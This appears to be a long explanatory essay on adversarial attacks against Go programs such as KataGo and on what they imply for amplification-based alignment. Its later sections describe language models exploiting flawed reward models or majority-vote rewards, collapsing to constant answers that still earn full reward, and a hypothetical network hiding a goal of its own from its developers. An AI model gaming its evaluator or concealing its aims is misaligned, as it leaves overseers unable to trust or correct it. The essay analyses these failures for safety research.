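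Chess could be harder to attack than Go. The adversary in Go gives up most of the board and wins it back with one large capture, whereas a chess player who falls that far behind usually has too few pieces left to win. Stockfish's known trouble with fortresses and stalemates mostly helps a losing opponent draw. To win regularly, an adversary would need a different kind of error, such as the misjudgement that led Stockfish to lose a rook against Leela, and a way to repeat it.

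## Attempts to train the errors away

KataGo's developers began training the program against the ring attack in December 2022, after the researchers who found the attack told them about it. Finding out whether this removed the error, narrowed it or moved it elsewhere required attacking the retrained program. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) did this for KataGo and for two defences of their own in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, using Wang and colleagues' method to train new adversaries.

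The researchers judged each defence partly by how much computing it took to beat. Anyone who uses as much computing as the victim's developers did can train an equally strong program and win half the games, so an attack is better evidence of a weakness the less computing it takes. They also checked whether each attack relied on blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid, and every successful attack did.

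### Starting games from ring positions

KataGo starts about 14% of its self-play games from positions that ordinary self-play rarely reaches. In December 2022, the developers added handwritten ring positions based on the adversary's games and used them in 0.08% of self-play games. That share grew to a few tenths of a percent as people playing online found other kinds of ring. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so some of the games end with the capture of a ring, and the value network learns from the result.

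The original adversary soon began losing to KataGo. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, reports that the May 2023 network beat it in 1,882 of 2,000 games without any search. After further training against this network, the adversary won 188 of 400 games when KataGo had 4,096 visits per move, and 7 of 40 when KataGo had 100,000. It still captured rings, but now built them at the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

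The table shows this attack and three later ones, with computing time in days on one Nvidia V100 graphics processor. Each total includes the time for any earlier adversary that the researchers started from.

| KataGo network | New attack | Adversary's wins | New attack training | Attack in total | KataGo's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Ring at the side | 47% at 4,096 visits | 1,155 | 3,378 | 25,888 |
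| December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits | 1,697 | 1,861 | 33,482 |
| December 2023 | Ring around a fixed shape | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 1,098 | 4,476 | 33,482 |
| May 2024 | Larger ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 293 | 3,671 | 41,511 |

By Tseng and colleagues' estimate, the last two networks are already stronger than any person at 64 visits.

In total, each attack took between 6% and 13% as much computation as KataGo's training, but most of that training had nothing to do with rings. The training run used about 10,400 processor-days between the last network without ring positions and the December 2023 network. If 0.3% of that went to games from ring positions, the defence took about 31 processor-days, far less than any of the attacks.

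The patches worked against the attacks they were made for. In February 2024, KataGo's developers added positions from the two attacks on the December 2023 network. Against the May 2024 network, the gift adversary lost all 200 games at 512 visits, and the ring adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The larger-ring attack then beat the patched network in more than half of its games, even at 65,536 visits.

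### The gift of two stones

The gift attack uses positional superko, a rule that forbids any move that recreates an earlier position of the whole board, and does not involve a ring. In this simplified example, V is a stone of the victim (KataGo), A is a stone of the adversary, and the dots are empty points. The adversary's other stones surround the first two points, and KataGo's other stones surround the third.

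```
.  V  .    before the gift
V  V  .    KataGo adds a stone
.  .  A    the adversary captures both stones
.  V  .    KataGo would like to recapture
```

The recapture would restore the position before the gift, so the superko rule forbids it. The adversary can then fill the middle point, which leaves the first point as a safe eye. If the adversary's group has another eye, stones that KataGo had treated as dead are now alive. Even without the superko rule, KataGo would gain nothing from the gift, because the recapture would only return the board to the earlier position.

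*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. KataGo first offered two stones at move 206, which did no harm at that point. The adversary made an eye at the top of the board with move 263, and another gift from KataGo at move 344 brought the adversary's whole group back to life. KataGo's gift on the left side at move 366 decided the game. KataGo could have escaped the rule by first making a threat elsewhere that the adversary had to answer, since the extra stones would have created a new position. The attack works best when few such threats are available.

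KataGo's network has an input that marks moves forbidden by superko, but when KataGo offers the gift, the forbidden recapture is still two moves away. David Wu found that changing the superko rule in these positions did not change the network's predictions. He points out that similar shapes are fairly common in ordinary games, where a different order of moves makes them harmless. His best guess is that the network has overgeneralised from those games, because the choice of superko rule almost never affects the result.

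After this mistake, KataGo loses the stones within two or three moves, much sooner than after misjudging a ring. A longer search therefore finds the problem more easily, and the adversary's win rate falls quickly as KataGo's visits increase. Pelrine copied the attack when KataGo had a single visit, but failed in several attempts at 256 and 512 visits.

Wu also found that older KataGo networks misjudged the same positions, so the training on rings did not create this error. For an attacker facing KataGo at 512 visits, it was still almost as if the error had moved. The old trap no longer worked, but an unrelated one did, and it took about 1,860 processor-days to find, compared with about 2,200 for the original ring attack. The new trap was much weaker than the old one at high visit counts. Tseng and colleagues did not train a new gift adversary against the May 2024 network, so the network's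 200 straight wins do not show whether the patch fixed this error or only narrowed it.

### A narrow attack on a broad weakness

The ring attack on the December 2023 network suggested that KataGo's training had made progress. The adversary built almost the same shape inside the ring every time, and Tseng and colleagues suspected that the training had left few other shapes that worked reliably. The attack was also hard for a person to use. Pelrine failed more than 20 times before he beat KataGo with it at 512 visits. In one game he had to disguise the last threat to the ring as an ordinary, valuable capture elsewhere.

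The larger ring showed that the December network had been easier to beat than this suggested. The researchers trained that adversary against the May 2024 network, but it also beat the December network in 35% of games at 65,536 visits. The adversary trained specifically against the December network had won 27%. Pelrine beat the December network with a large ring after only two failed attempts, this time at 4,096 visits.

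The weakness to large rings already existed in December, but the first attack missed it. Tseng and colleagues think the first adversary happened to learn a less effective shape, and that its long series of practice opponents slowed it down. The effort an attack takes is therefore only an upper limit on how hard a program is to beat. If one adversary takes longer than the last, the defence may have improved, or the adversary may have learned a poor strategy.

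### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers could add training positions only after someone had found an attack, so Tseng and colleagues tried to automate both the attacks and the training against them. They started with the original adversary and, as its victim, the KataGo network of June 2022, which had not been trained on rings. In each round they trained the victim against the latest adversary until the victim's win rate stopped rising, then trained the adversary against the new victim.

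The victim played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself. In the games against the adversary, it learned only from its own moves, so these games supplied about 10% of its training data. In trial runs, a share of 20% or more often made the victim much weaker at ordinary Go, while 5% or less slowed its progress against the adversary.

The table shows how many processor-days each round took. The last column shows how much search the researchers were giving the victim by the end of the adversary's training.

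| Round | Defence | Attack | Victim's visits at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |

Attacks used about 18 times as much computing as defences. Each victim quickly learned to beat the latest adversary in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. It also kept beating the earlier ones, because its training data included games from every previous round. But its win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversaries play badly by normal standards. In the ninth round, the victim's win rate during training stayed at around 97%.

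The adversaries from rounds 5, 6 and 8 made slow progress and did poorly against victims with 16 or more visits, probably because they got stuck on weak versions of the attack. The ninth adversary, which was trained for longer, won 59% of its games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It also beat every earlier victim at 4,096 visits, including the three that had seemed safe.

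Training the ninth adversary and all those before it took 7,337 processor-days, or 26% of the final victim's total of 28,296, which includes the adversaries it trained against. The defence also weakened ordinary play, leaving the final victim about 107 Elo points below the original KataGo network at 4,096 visits, though still far stronger than any person.

All nine adversaries captured rings. They varied the size and position of the ring and the stones inside it, and the last one tended to start with a diamond of four stones in the centre. Tseng and colleagues say these differences hardly matter to a human player, who could defend against all the attacks after learning to defend against one.

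### Two new attacks on the final victim

An outside attacker would not have the adversaries from earlier rounds to build on. To simulate such an attacker, the researchers took an early version of the original adversary, from before it had learned to use rings, and trained it against the final victim alone. It learned its own method of capturing rings and won 81% of its games at 512 visits. Its training used 1,401 processor-days in total, about 5% of the victim's.

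This adversary gets the victim to build its ring with bamboo joints. A bamboo joint is two pairs of stones with a narrow gap between them. It is normally a very secure connection, because if the opponent plays on one point in the gap, the owner plays on the other. In a game described in *Iterated adversarial training*, also from the project's website, the adversary spent over 100 moves surrounding the ring and then threatened to split the joints. The victim connected them at moves 218 and 220, which used up the ring's liberties. After one more mistake, it lost the whole ring at move 223. Throughout the game, the adversary left stones that the victim could have captured at once.

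Another adversary started from the finished version of the original attack. It passes for its first few moves, for reasons nobody fully understands, and then builds a fairly conventional ring. After only 211 days of new training (2,434 in total), it won 91% of its games at 512 visits.

Both attacks rarely worked against longer searches, winning 4% and 5% of games at 4,096 visits, compared with 97% for the original attack against the undefended KataGo. The training seems to have narrowed the error considerably for an attacker without access to the earlier rounds. But the original adversary also learned to beat long searches only late in its training, so the new ones might do the same with more training. The ninth adversary won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, so an attack that works against long searches does exist.

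The shorter-range attacks do not depend on the adversary searching more than the victim. When Tseng and colleagues removed the search from the gift adversary and the two new ring adversaries, these adversaries still won 13% to 29% of games against victims with 512 visits.

### Replacing the convolutional network

To test whether convolution caused the misjudged rings, Tseng and colleagues built a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of transformer designed for images. The network had 16 layers and learned from self-play for 563 processor-days.

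The program was weaker than KataGo with the same amount of computing, but it reached the level of the best human players at 32,768 visits. It won two of three games against professionals. *Vision transformer*, the project's page on these games, says it lost the other after falling behind in the flying dagger opening. Its training had not included KataGo's special positions from that opening. It won the rematch, in which its opponent agreed to avoid the opening.

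The original ring adversary won 2.5% of its games against the transformer at 512 visits without further training. After 409 days of training against the transformer, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Counting its earlier training, the adversary took 2,632 days to train, nearly five times as many as the transformer. But the transformer still made mistakes an amateur would avoid, and Pelrine beat it at 65,536 visits with a ring of his own.

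The researchers also trained a small convolutional network with the same settings. It did badly against the adversary trained against the transformer, so that adversary was not exploiting a flaw specific to transformers. Both networks became more vulnerable to the original ring attack as they got stronger at ordinary Go. The convolutional network became vulnerable at a lower playing strength, which suggests the transformer may have helped a little.

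A much deeper transformer might do better, but distance across the board does not seem to be the main obstacle, because the transformer tested misjudged a ring even on an 11×11 board. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play, which gives a program little reason to explore such positions. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work from the research organisation FAR.AI, also mentions the possibility that something about the game itself makes rings hard to learn.

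### A network that learned without self-play

An experiment on a different question gives some evidence that self-play is not the only cause of the errors. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2025), Ju, Wu and colleagues trained two networks for the full-sized board on a million games between strong human players. One was purely convolutional, and the other alternated convolutional and transformer layers. The researchers then had the original adversary play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring.

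The adversary beat the convolutional network in 70% of these games and the mixed network in 24%. Even without self-play, the convolutional network had learned to misjudge rings, presumably because rings are rare in human games too. But it was much smaller and weaker than KataGo, so KataGo's error could have an additional cause.

The result for the mixed network is promising, and the network was also stronger than the convolutional one in ordinary games. But Ju and colleagues tested it only against the old adversary. KataGo's networks also did well against that adversary before new ones beat them.

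### Too little data or poor generalisation?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that the defences do not generalise well enough. Training protects a network against the attacks in its data, but a slightly different ring can still beat it, even though a beginner who has learned the idea would recognise both. They think this gives attackers the advantage, because an attacker needs to find only one attack that the training did not cover.

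Wu puts more emphasis on how many situations a ring can create. The ring may be large or small and have a large eye, a small eye or none. Its connections may be solid or loose, and the stones inside it may be alive, dead or undecided. The ring may be racing to capture a group outside, making its own eyes, or both. Even with three sizes of ring, these features give 162 combinations, before counting the liberties of each group or the repeated captures known as kos. Wu thinks an adversary finds one or two weaknesses more or less by chance and then has little reason to look for the rest.

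KataGo's ring data may be spread thinly, while ordinary fights come up in nearly every game. KataGo's training site lists about 95 million training games since November 2020, or roughly 17 million a year. If 0.08% of those started from ring positions, there would be about 14,000 such games a year. At 0.3%, there would be about 50,000, or roughly 300 for each of the 162 combinations.

The two views overlap, since Wu agrees that too little of what the network learns from ordinary fights carries over to rings. They differ on how much additional data is likely to help. If the main problem is a shortage of examples, each new batch of rings should make the next attack harder to find. So far the evidence is mixed. The positions added in February 2024 reduced the success of the latest ring attack much faster than the first batch had reduced the success of the original attack, which could mean that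 KataGo was building on what it had already learned. But the latest attack used nearly the same shape every time, so it may also have been easier to learn to defend against. The next successful attack needed less new training than the one before.

### KataGo's transformers and later fixes

KataGo's move to transformers in 2026 is a chance to repeat the test with much stronger networks. AI Sensei, a service that uses KataGo to analyse people's games, has switched to the strongest of them and reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" with the same amount of search. This is encouraging, but AI Sensei does not mention rings. Nobody seems to have published results for these networks on ring positions or trained an adversary against them. No published attack on a leading Go program from 2025 or 2026 appears to go beyond those of Tseng and colleagues.

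KataGo's developers were still training its official networks to fix blind spots in April 2025. For that reason, according to KataGo's page of extra networks, a strong network trained by outside users might fall behind the official ones on blind spots. According to the same page, Go networks in general are relatively weak at judging very large groups and races to capture them, and small networks are weaker still. Many ring attacks end in such a race.

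### Training against many opponents

Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, since defending against any one attack takes little computation. But finding each attack took an average of about 570 processor-days over their nine rounds. At that rate, finding one for each of the 162 combinations above would take about 92,000 processor-days, more than twice the computation used to train KataGo up to May 2024. They suggest looking for methods that need less computation, such as latent adversarial training, which disturbs a network's internal numbers instead of searching for a real position that causes the same mistake.

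Another proposal is to replace ordinary self-play with training against a population of different strategies. In policy-space response oracles (PSRO), the program keeps its earlier strategies, finds a mixture of them that is hard to exploit, and trains a new strategy to beat that mixture. The new strategy joins the population and the process repeats. A strategy that captures rings could then stay in the population even if it loses to everything except the strongest program, whereas self-play would discard it. Training would still have to discover the ring strategy first, which took Wang and colleagues' adversary about a million games against a single fixed target.

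DeepNash, a program for the board game Stratego, uses a different method to approximate a Nash equilibrium and shows that the method can work in a very large game. Tseng and colleagues did not test DeepNash's method or PSRO on Go, and it is unclear whether either could match KataGo's ordinary strength with a reasonable amount of computation.

They also suggest updating the victim while an attacker is still learning to beat it. This could help a program available only through an online service, because the attacker would no longer have a fixed target to train against. KataGo's networks are free to download, so an attacker can always keep an old copy to practise against, although the finished attack might then fail against the current version.

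## Whether this is a working case of amplification

Paul Christiano was more interested in how AlphaGo Zero improved than in how well it played. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he described it as a proof of concept for a way to produce AI systems that are both powerful and aligned, meaning they try to do what people want.

In his comparison, the network is the weak judge, MCTS amplifies it, and training distils the result back into the network. Each better network makes the next search stronger, so the search results used for training keep improving. Outside Go, the weak judge might be a system that answers questions, and amplifying it could mean calling it several times to break a hard question into pieces and answer each one.

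Christiano hoped this would avoid a basic problem with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise a numerical reward. It is unclear where to get a reward that accurately reflects what people care about. AlphaGo Zero's loop instead improves the network repeatedly, moving it towards a fixed point where search no longer changes its answers. If the first version of a system were aligned and every improvement preserved that alignment, all later versions would be aligned too.

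AlphaGo Zero is evidence about the loop, but MCTS itself would not be a suitable improvement step. Christiano wrote that using it to achieve a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. A search finds the actions that score highest, and a simple goal leaves out much of what people want. For example, Christiano and colleagues warn that an AI trained to maximise users' reported satisfaction might manipulate them into giving high ratings. Christiano thought letting a nearly aligned system "think longer" might be safer.

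### Does the comparison describe AlphaGo Zero correctly?

The LessWrong user fig objects to two statements about AlphaGo Zero in Christiano's post: that supervised learning trains the two networks, and that the program searches once it has them. Fig thinks this sounds more like the original AlphaGo, which searched only in actual matches. But the post also says, correctly, that AlphaGo Zero's network learns from the search and that the search improves with the network. The wording fig objects to is loose, but the post's argument doesn't depend on it.

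The other objection is to Christiano's remark that the amplification consists of MCTS plus a "rollout" to see who wins. In Go programming, a rollout is a fast game that the search plays to the end to evaluate a position, and AlphaGo Zero's search does not use rollouts. Christiano may have meant the self-play game. fig rejects this reading because the remark is about how the search improves on the network's judgement, while the self-play games supply training results.

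This objection points to a real gap in the comparison, because only the policy network is trained on the search's output. The value network is trained on game results rather than on the output of many calls to a weak evaluator.

### Can a Go program be misaligned?

People usually measure a Go program only by whether it wins, so it is hard to see what AlphaGo Zero could show about alignment as opposed to capability. *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment* (Alex Mennen, 2018) distinguishes the two. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, another name for Christiano's method.) A program that tries to win but plays badly is aligned and weak, while one that is very good at steering games towards something other than a win is capable and misaligned. A programmer could build the second kind by giving MCTS a value network with arbitrary scores.

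By this definition, AlphaGo Zero is slightly misaligned whenever it overrates a lost position, because the search then tries to reach it. Mennen argues that the search also corrects such mistakes when the scores of later positions contradict them. Amplification therefore improves both capability and alignment, while distillation loses some of each because the copy is imperfect. Since AlphaGo Zero works, the gains must outweigh the losses. Mennen concludes that distillation doesn't have to be perfect, as long as the next round of amplification corrects the problems it causes.

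KataGo's trouble with rings shows how this condition can fail, because the scores of later positions don't reveal the mistake until the capture is close. The gains can outweigh the losses across all games even though one kind of mistake persists through every round.

### The average case and the worst case

On average, the search clearly evaluates positions better than the network, as AlphaGo Zero's tournament results showed. In Hex, later networks outperformed earlier searches, which is good evidence that amplification and distillation can work together for a long time.

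The worst-case benefit of search depends on whether it reaches positions where the network is right or the game is over. A short search was enough to fix KataGo's passing error, but even a very long one did not make KataGo safe from the ring attack. Relying on amplification for safety would require a way to tell which kind of mistake is present, and KataGo's own confidence did not provide one.

### Is the distilling step safe?

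One commenter on Christiano's post called making distillation safe the hardest challenge of the whole approach. Ordinary supervised learning trains a network to match the amplified system on the training examples, but the network can still behave badly on other inputs. A reply suggested adversarial training, formal verification and tools for inspecting a network's internals. The first commenter doubted that a developer who accepted such restrictions could keep up with others, and gave that developer only a 30% chance of finishing within ten times the time others would need.

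The Go experiments were a small test of adversarial training. The training made the program only modestly weaker at ordinary Go but did not protect it from new ring attacks, so for Go, at least, effectiveness was a bigger problem than competitiveness.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, considers a more serious failure, in which a network might learn an aim of its own that happens to produce the right answers in training, and might hide that aim from its developers. Hubinger describes a version of amplification in which a person, helped by an earlier copy of the model, regularly inspects the new one using adversarial attacks and tools that examine its internals.

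The nearest equivalent in Go would be a long search that checks the network's immediate answers. This would have caught the passing error but missed many of the rings, because the search gets its scores from the same network. Looking inside the network might help, since a few of KataGo's channels respond strongly to rings. But the researchers found those channels when they already knew from an attack what to look for.

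### What ties the loop to the truth

A game of Go has a winner even if both sides play at random. Another commenter on Christiano's post argued that this keeps the network from "departing reality entirely". Someone who appears to be Christiano replied, agreeing that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded than amplification in general and more likely to be stable.

Many human questions have no equivalent of a game's final score. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. A developer could train an AI on how such systems turn out, but each result would take about ten years to arrive. With amplification, a person would ask copies of the AI about the costs, usefulness and risks of each design, then decide how much each consideration matters. The AI would learn to answer those questions from still smaller ones.

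The two loops also have different fixed points. With exact training on every position, a game program's fixed point is Shannon's f, which is correct by definition. Hubinger explains that the fixed point for a person helped by an AI is a hypothetical tree of people called HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". Each person in the tree answers a question by consulting others, who can consult others in turn. Reaching HCH exactly would take unlimited data, training time and network size. Even then, the answers would be only as good as the people in the tree and how they divided up the questions.

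### Experiments without a final score

Christiano and colleagues tested whether the loop could work without an external reward. They used five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written procedure in place of the person. The procedure split each question into smaller ones, passed them to the network and combined the answers. A second network learned to imitate the procedure, so the researchers did not have to run it for every training example.

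| Task | What the network has to find | Calls to the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item ends up after repeated rearrangement | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined in terms of others | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points in a network of links | 24,000 |
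| Wildcard search | The sum of all values matching a pattern | 10,000 |

In the first task, a fixed rule sends each of up to 64 items to a new place, and the network must predict where an item will be after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find an item's place after 20 applications, the procedure queries where it will be after 10, then queries where an item starting there will be after 10 more. The procedure can also look up the result of a single application, which is always correct.

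The network starts by answering at random. It first learns questions about two or three applications, which the procedure can answer from lookups alone. The procedure can then use those answers to solve questions about four to seven applications, and so on. Correct answers spread from the lookups to harder questions, much as repeated search carries true results back from the end of a game.

The network learned all five tasks almost as quickly as one trained directly on correct answers, though it needed somewhat more training steps and about twice as much computation per question. But direct training required tens of millions of correct examples, while the procedure supplied only thousands of decompositions.

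Mistakes can spread in the same way. Suppose the network is right about two applications 99% of the time. A question about four applications needs two such answers, so the combined answer is right about 98% of the time if the errors are independent. If each new level copied these errors exactly, accuracy would fall to about 85% for 32 applications. In the experiments, the network was always somewhat less accurate than its amplified version, but it kept training on the easier questions, and improvements on those reduced the errors on harder ones.

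The experiments therefore removed the final score but still relied on correct lookups and a procedure that combined answers correctly. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can break up messy real questions. They also warn that the training questions must cover every smaller question that comes up in answering a larger one. KataGo's training failed to meet a similar condition for rings.

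### Language models that learn from their own votes

A language model can amplify itself by answering the same question many times and taking the most common answer. If a question has two possible answers and the model is right 60% of the time, the majority of 33 independent answers will be right about 88% of the time. But if the model is right only 40% of the time, the majority will be right about 12% of the time, because more calls make the majority more likely to match the answer the model gives most often.

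Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained a model on such votes. The model answered each maths problem 32 times and received a reward for every answer that agreed with the majority. With two sets of training problems, its best results on new problems matched those of a model trained on the correct answers. With a third, harder set, it improved for 400 to 600 steps and then got much worse, writing essentially random text followed by the same final answer to almost any problem.

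This is the language-model version of Samuel's square-counting evaluator, which matched its own look-ahead but was useless. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that, after 846 steps of training on votes, correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a physics problem, and received full reward both times because all its attempts at each problem gave the same answer.

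*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on votes for a single question makes the model's most likely answer certain, whether it is right or wrong. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, likewise concludes that consensus does not independently guarantee correctness. This does not explain why Shafayat and colleagues' model got better at new problems before it collapsed.

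*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains the improvement by looking at many questions together. Each training step adds up the weight changes from hundreds of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. If 64 wrong votes each push the weights by one unit, the total is about eight units when the directions are unrelated and 64 when they are all the same.

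To test this, Wilson and colleagues reversed some of the correct rewards and measured how this changed the direction of training. In the table, 1 means the same direction as training on correct answers, 0 means an unrelated direction, and a negative number means a partly opposite direction.

| Source of the wrong rewards | Share of rewards wrong | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
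| Reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| Reversed according to answer length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Reversed according to answer length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Reversed according to answer length | 31% | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1. In theory, reversing each reward at random with probability ε multiplies the size of the average training step by 1 − 2ε without changing its direction. At 20%, the average step is 60% as large. Reversing the same share of rewards by a common rule changes the direction.

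KataGo's ring error looks like the second kind. The network makes a similar mistake about many different rings, so adding up more of its judgements would not cancel the error.

Scattered errors also do some harm. Before training, the most common of 64 answers was correct on 74.7% of test problems. After 20 training steps, this rose to 77.2% for the model trained on votes and 84.5% for the model trained on correct answers. The runs were also too short to rule out a collapse like the one Shafayat and colleagues saw after hundreds of steps. They suggest checking the model on a small set of problems with known answers to stop training before it collapses, but this again relies on an outside source of truth.

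### Training the judge on longer checking

DeepSeek's system for mathematical proofs comes closer to Christiano's idea because it trains the judge itself. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) began with a verifier, a language model that looks for flaws in a proof and scores it 0, 0.5 or 1. The verifier learned from proofs scored by human experts. A second judge, also trained on experts' scores, checks whether the flaws the verifier reports are real.

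As the model that writes the proofs improves, its mistakes become harder to spot. To label a new proof, the system runs the verifier many times and has the second judge check each reported flaw several times. If the second judge confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no analysis finds a real flaw, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. The verifier then trains on these labels, so the result of a single run comes closer to the combined result of many runs.

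In the last two rounds, this process replaced human labels completely, and spot checks found that its scores agreed well with the experts'. The finished system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, with human experts grading the proofs. These results show that the loop did not produce a verifier that approves everything, but since they measure the whole system, we can't tell from them how much the automatic labels added.

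Repeated checking works well for flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each analysis has a one-in-five chance of detecting a flaw, 16 independent analyses will all miss it only about 3% of the time. But if the verifier never detects a proof's only flaw, the proof gets a perfect score however many times it is checked, and training then reinforces the mistake. Shao and colleagues also found that a model that wrote a proof and judged it in the same answer tended to rate it correct, even when the separate verifier easily found flaws.

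*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) uses repeated judgements to train the solver instead. A model writes several solutions to each question and runs three kinds of check on them, repeating each check. It then trains on the solutions that pass every time. Repeating the checks makes the selection stricter, but the same model solves and judges, so the two roles can share a blind spot, as KataGo's two sides do in self-play.

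### Copying a stronger teacher

Stockfish's training on Leela's evaluations is not amplification in Christiano's sense, because a stronger Stockfish does not improve the Leela evaluations it trains on next. Stockfish's first networks, from 2020, were much closer to amplification because they learned from Stockfish's own searches.

The difference matters for trust as well as strength. In Christiano's proposal, developers trust a new system because they trust the previous one and the step that improved it. A student that copies an outside teacher has no trusted predecessor, so its developers have to trust the teacher.

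One advantage of an outside teacher is that its lessons don't contain the student's own mistakes. Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) used one for this reason in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. They trained separate programs to play board games by self-play and search, then turned the searches into written explanations of the best move, an alternative and the likely reply. Training on these explanations raised a small language model's win rate in games it had not trained on from 15% to 45%. Its average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, even though it had trained only on games. This is an impressive result for distillation, but the language model never took part in the searches it learned from.

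The chess model QUEEN combines the two approaches. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) connected a language model to one of Leela's networks. In each round, QUEEN explains a position, suggests three moves and explains the positions they lead to. Another language model combines these explanations into a better one for the original position, and QUEEN trains on the result. Stockfish removes combined explanations whose main line is worse than the original explanation's.

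Over seven rounds, QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1,782 to 2,697, about the level of a typical grandmaster on the chess site Lichess. Each estimate comes from only 32 games, so a drop of 105 points in the fifth round may be noise. The overall gain is too large to be noise, but it's limited evidence for amplification. Leela's network already plays better than QUEEN without searching, so some of the gain may come from learning to use information already in that network. Stockfish was also available to catch mistakes.

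QUEEN's explanations improved less convincingly than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had written QUEEN's first training examples, graded both models' explanations on their use of chess concepts, giving QUEEN 2.76 out of 5 and itself 3.61. It may have favoured its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the weaker explanations. Stockfish can reject a bad move, but nothing in the training loop checks whether a sentence about a pin or a fork is true, so false claims can pass from one round to the next.

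### Will a system exploit a flawed evaluator?

Many proposals for aligning AI use one model to train or supervise another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the main model's answers, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the main model learns to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Adam Gleave, one of the researchers who attacked KataGo, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that exploitable helper models will cause a wide variety of these proposals to fail. If a reward model has a weakness like KataGo's, the main model may learn to exploit it instead of doing its task.

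In online discussions of this argument and the KataGo attacks, a commenter whom Gleave addresses as Ryan disagreed. Ryan accepts that the main model will find mistakes in the reward model, but argues that people will then see the resulting answers and give them low ratings, which will correct the reward model. The reward model only needs to be accurate about the kinds of answers the main model currently gives. On this view, a flawed evaluator increases the number of human ratings needed for training but doesn't make training fail. Ryan thinks the same is true of schemes in which AI systems help people supervise other AI systems.

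Gleave largely agreed about ordinary training with regular new ratings. He wrote that, at worst, the model would go from one exploit to the next and be useless but probably not very dangerous. He thought the number of extra ratings could still be a serious problem, because it might grow exponentially if people had to correct most exploits individually. He also worried that rewarding bad behaviour for a while could strengthen a part of the model that then learned to fool the training process. Ryan saw little reason to expect this, and thought companies would fix the problem early because it would make their products worse.

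The nine rounds of attack and defence in Go support part of each view. Correcting the victim after each attack took few resources and the corrections lasted, which is roughly what Ryan would predict. But each correction left other rings that the adversary could exploit. The adversaries trained only to win, whereas language model developers often penalise a model for moving too far from its original behaviour, which makes exploits harder to reach.

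Wilson and colleagues also measured a reward model, and its updates agreed in direction with those from the correct answers at 0.98. Its errors were strongly shared between questions, but at the start of training they changed the direction of the updates only slightly. That favours Ryan's view for early training, but doesn't show what happens later, when the main model may have found the errors.

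The disagreement is sharpest for tasks too complicated for people to judge, which are the tasks amplification is meant for. In the Go experiments, the rules determined the winner every time the victim fell for a new trap, so the victim was then trained on the correct result. Ryan's argument depends on people noticing when the main model has fooled its evaluator, but Gleave points out that they may be unable to do so on tasks they can't judge.
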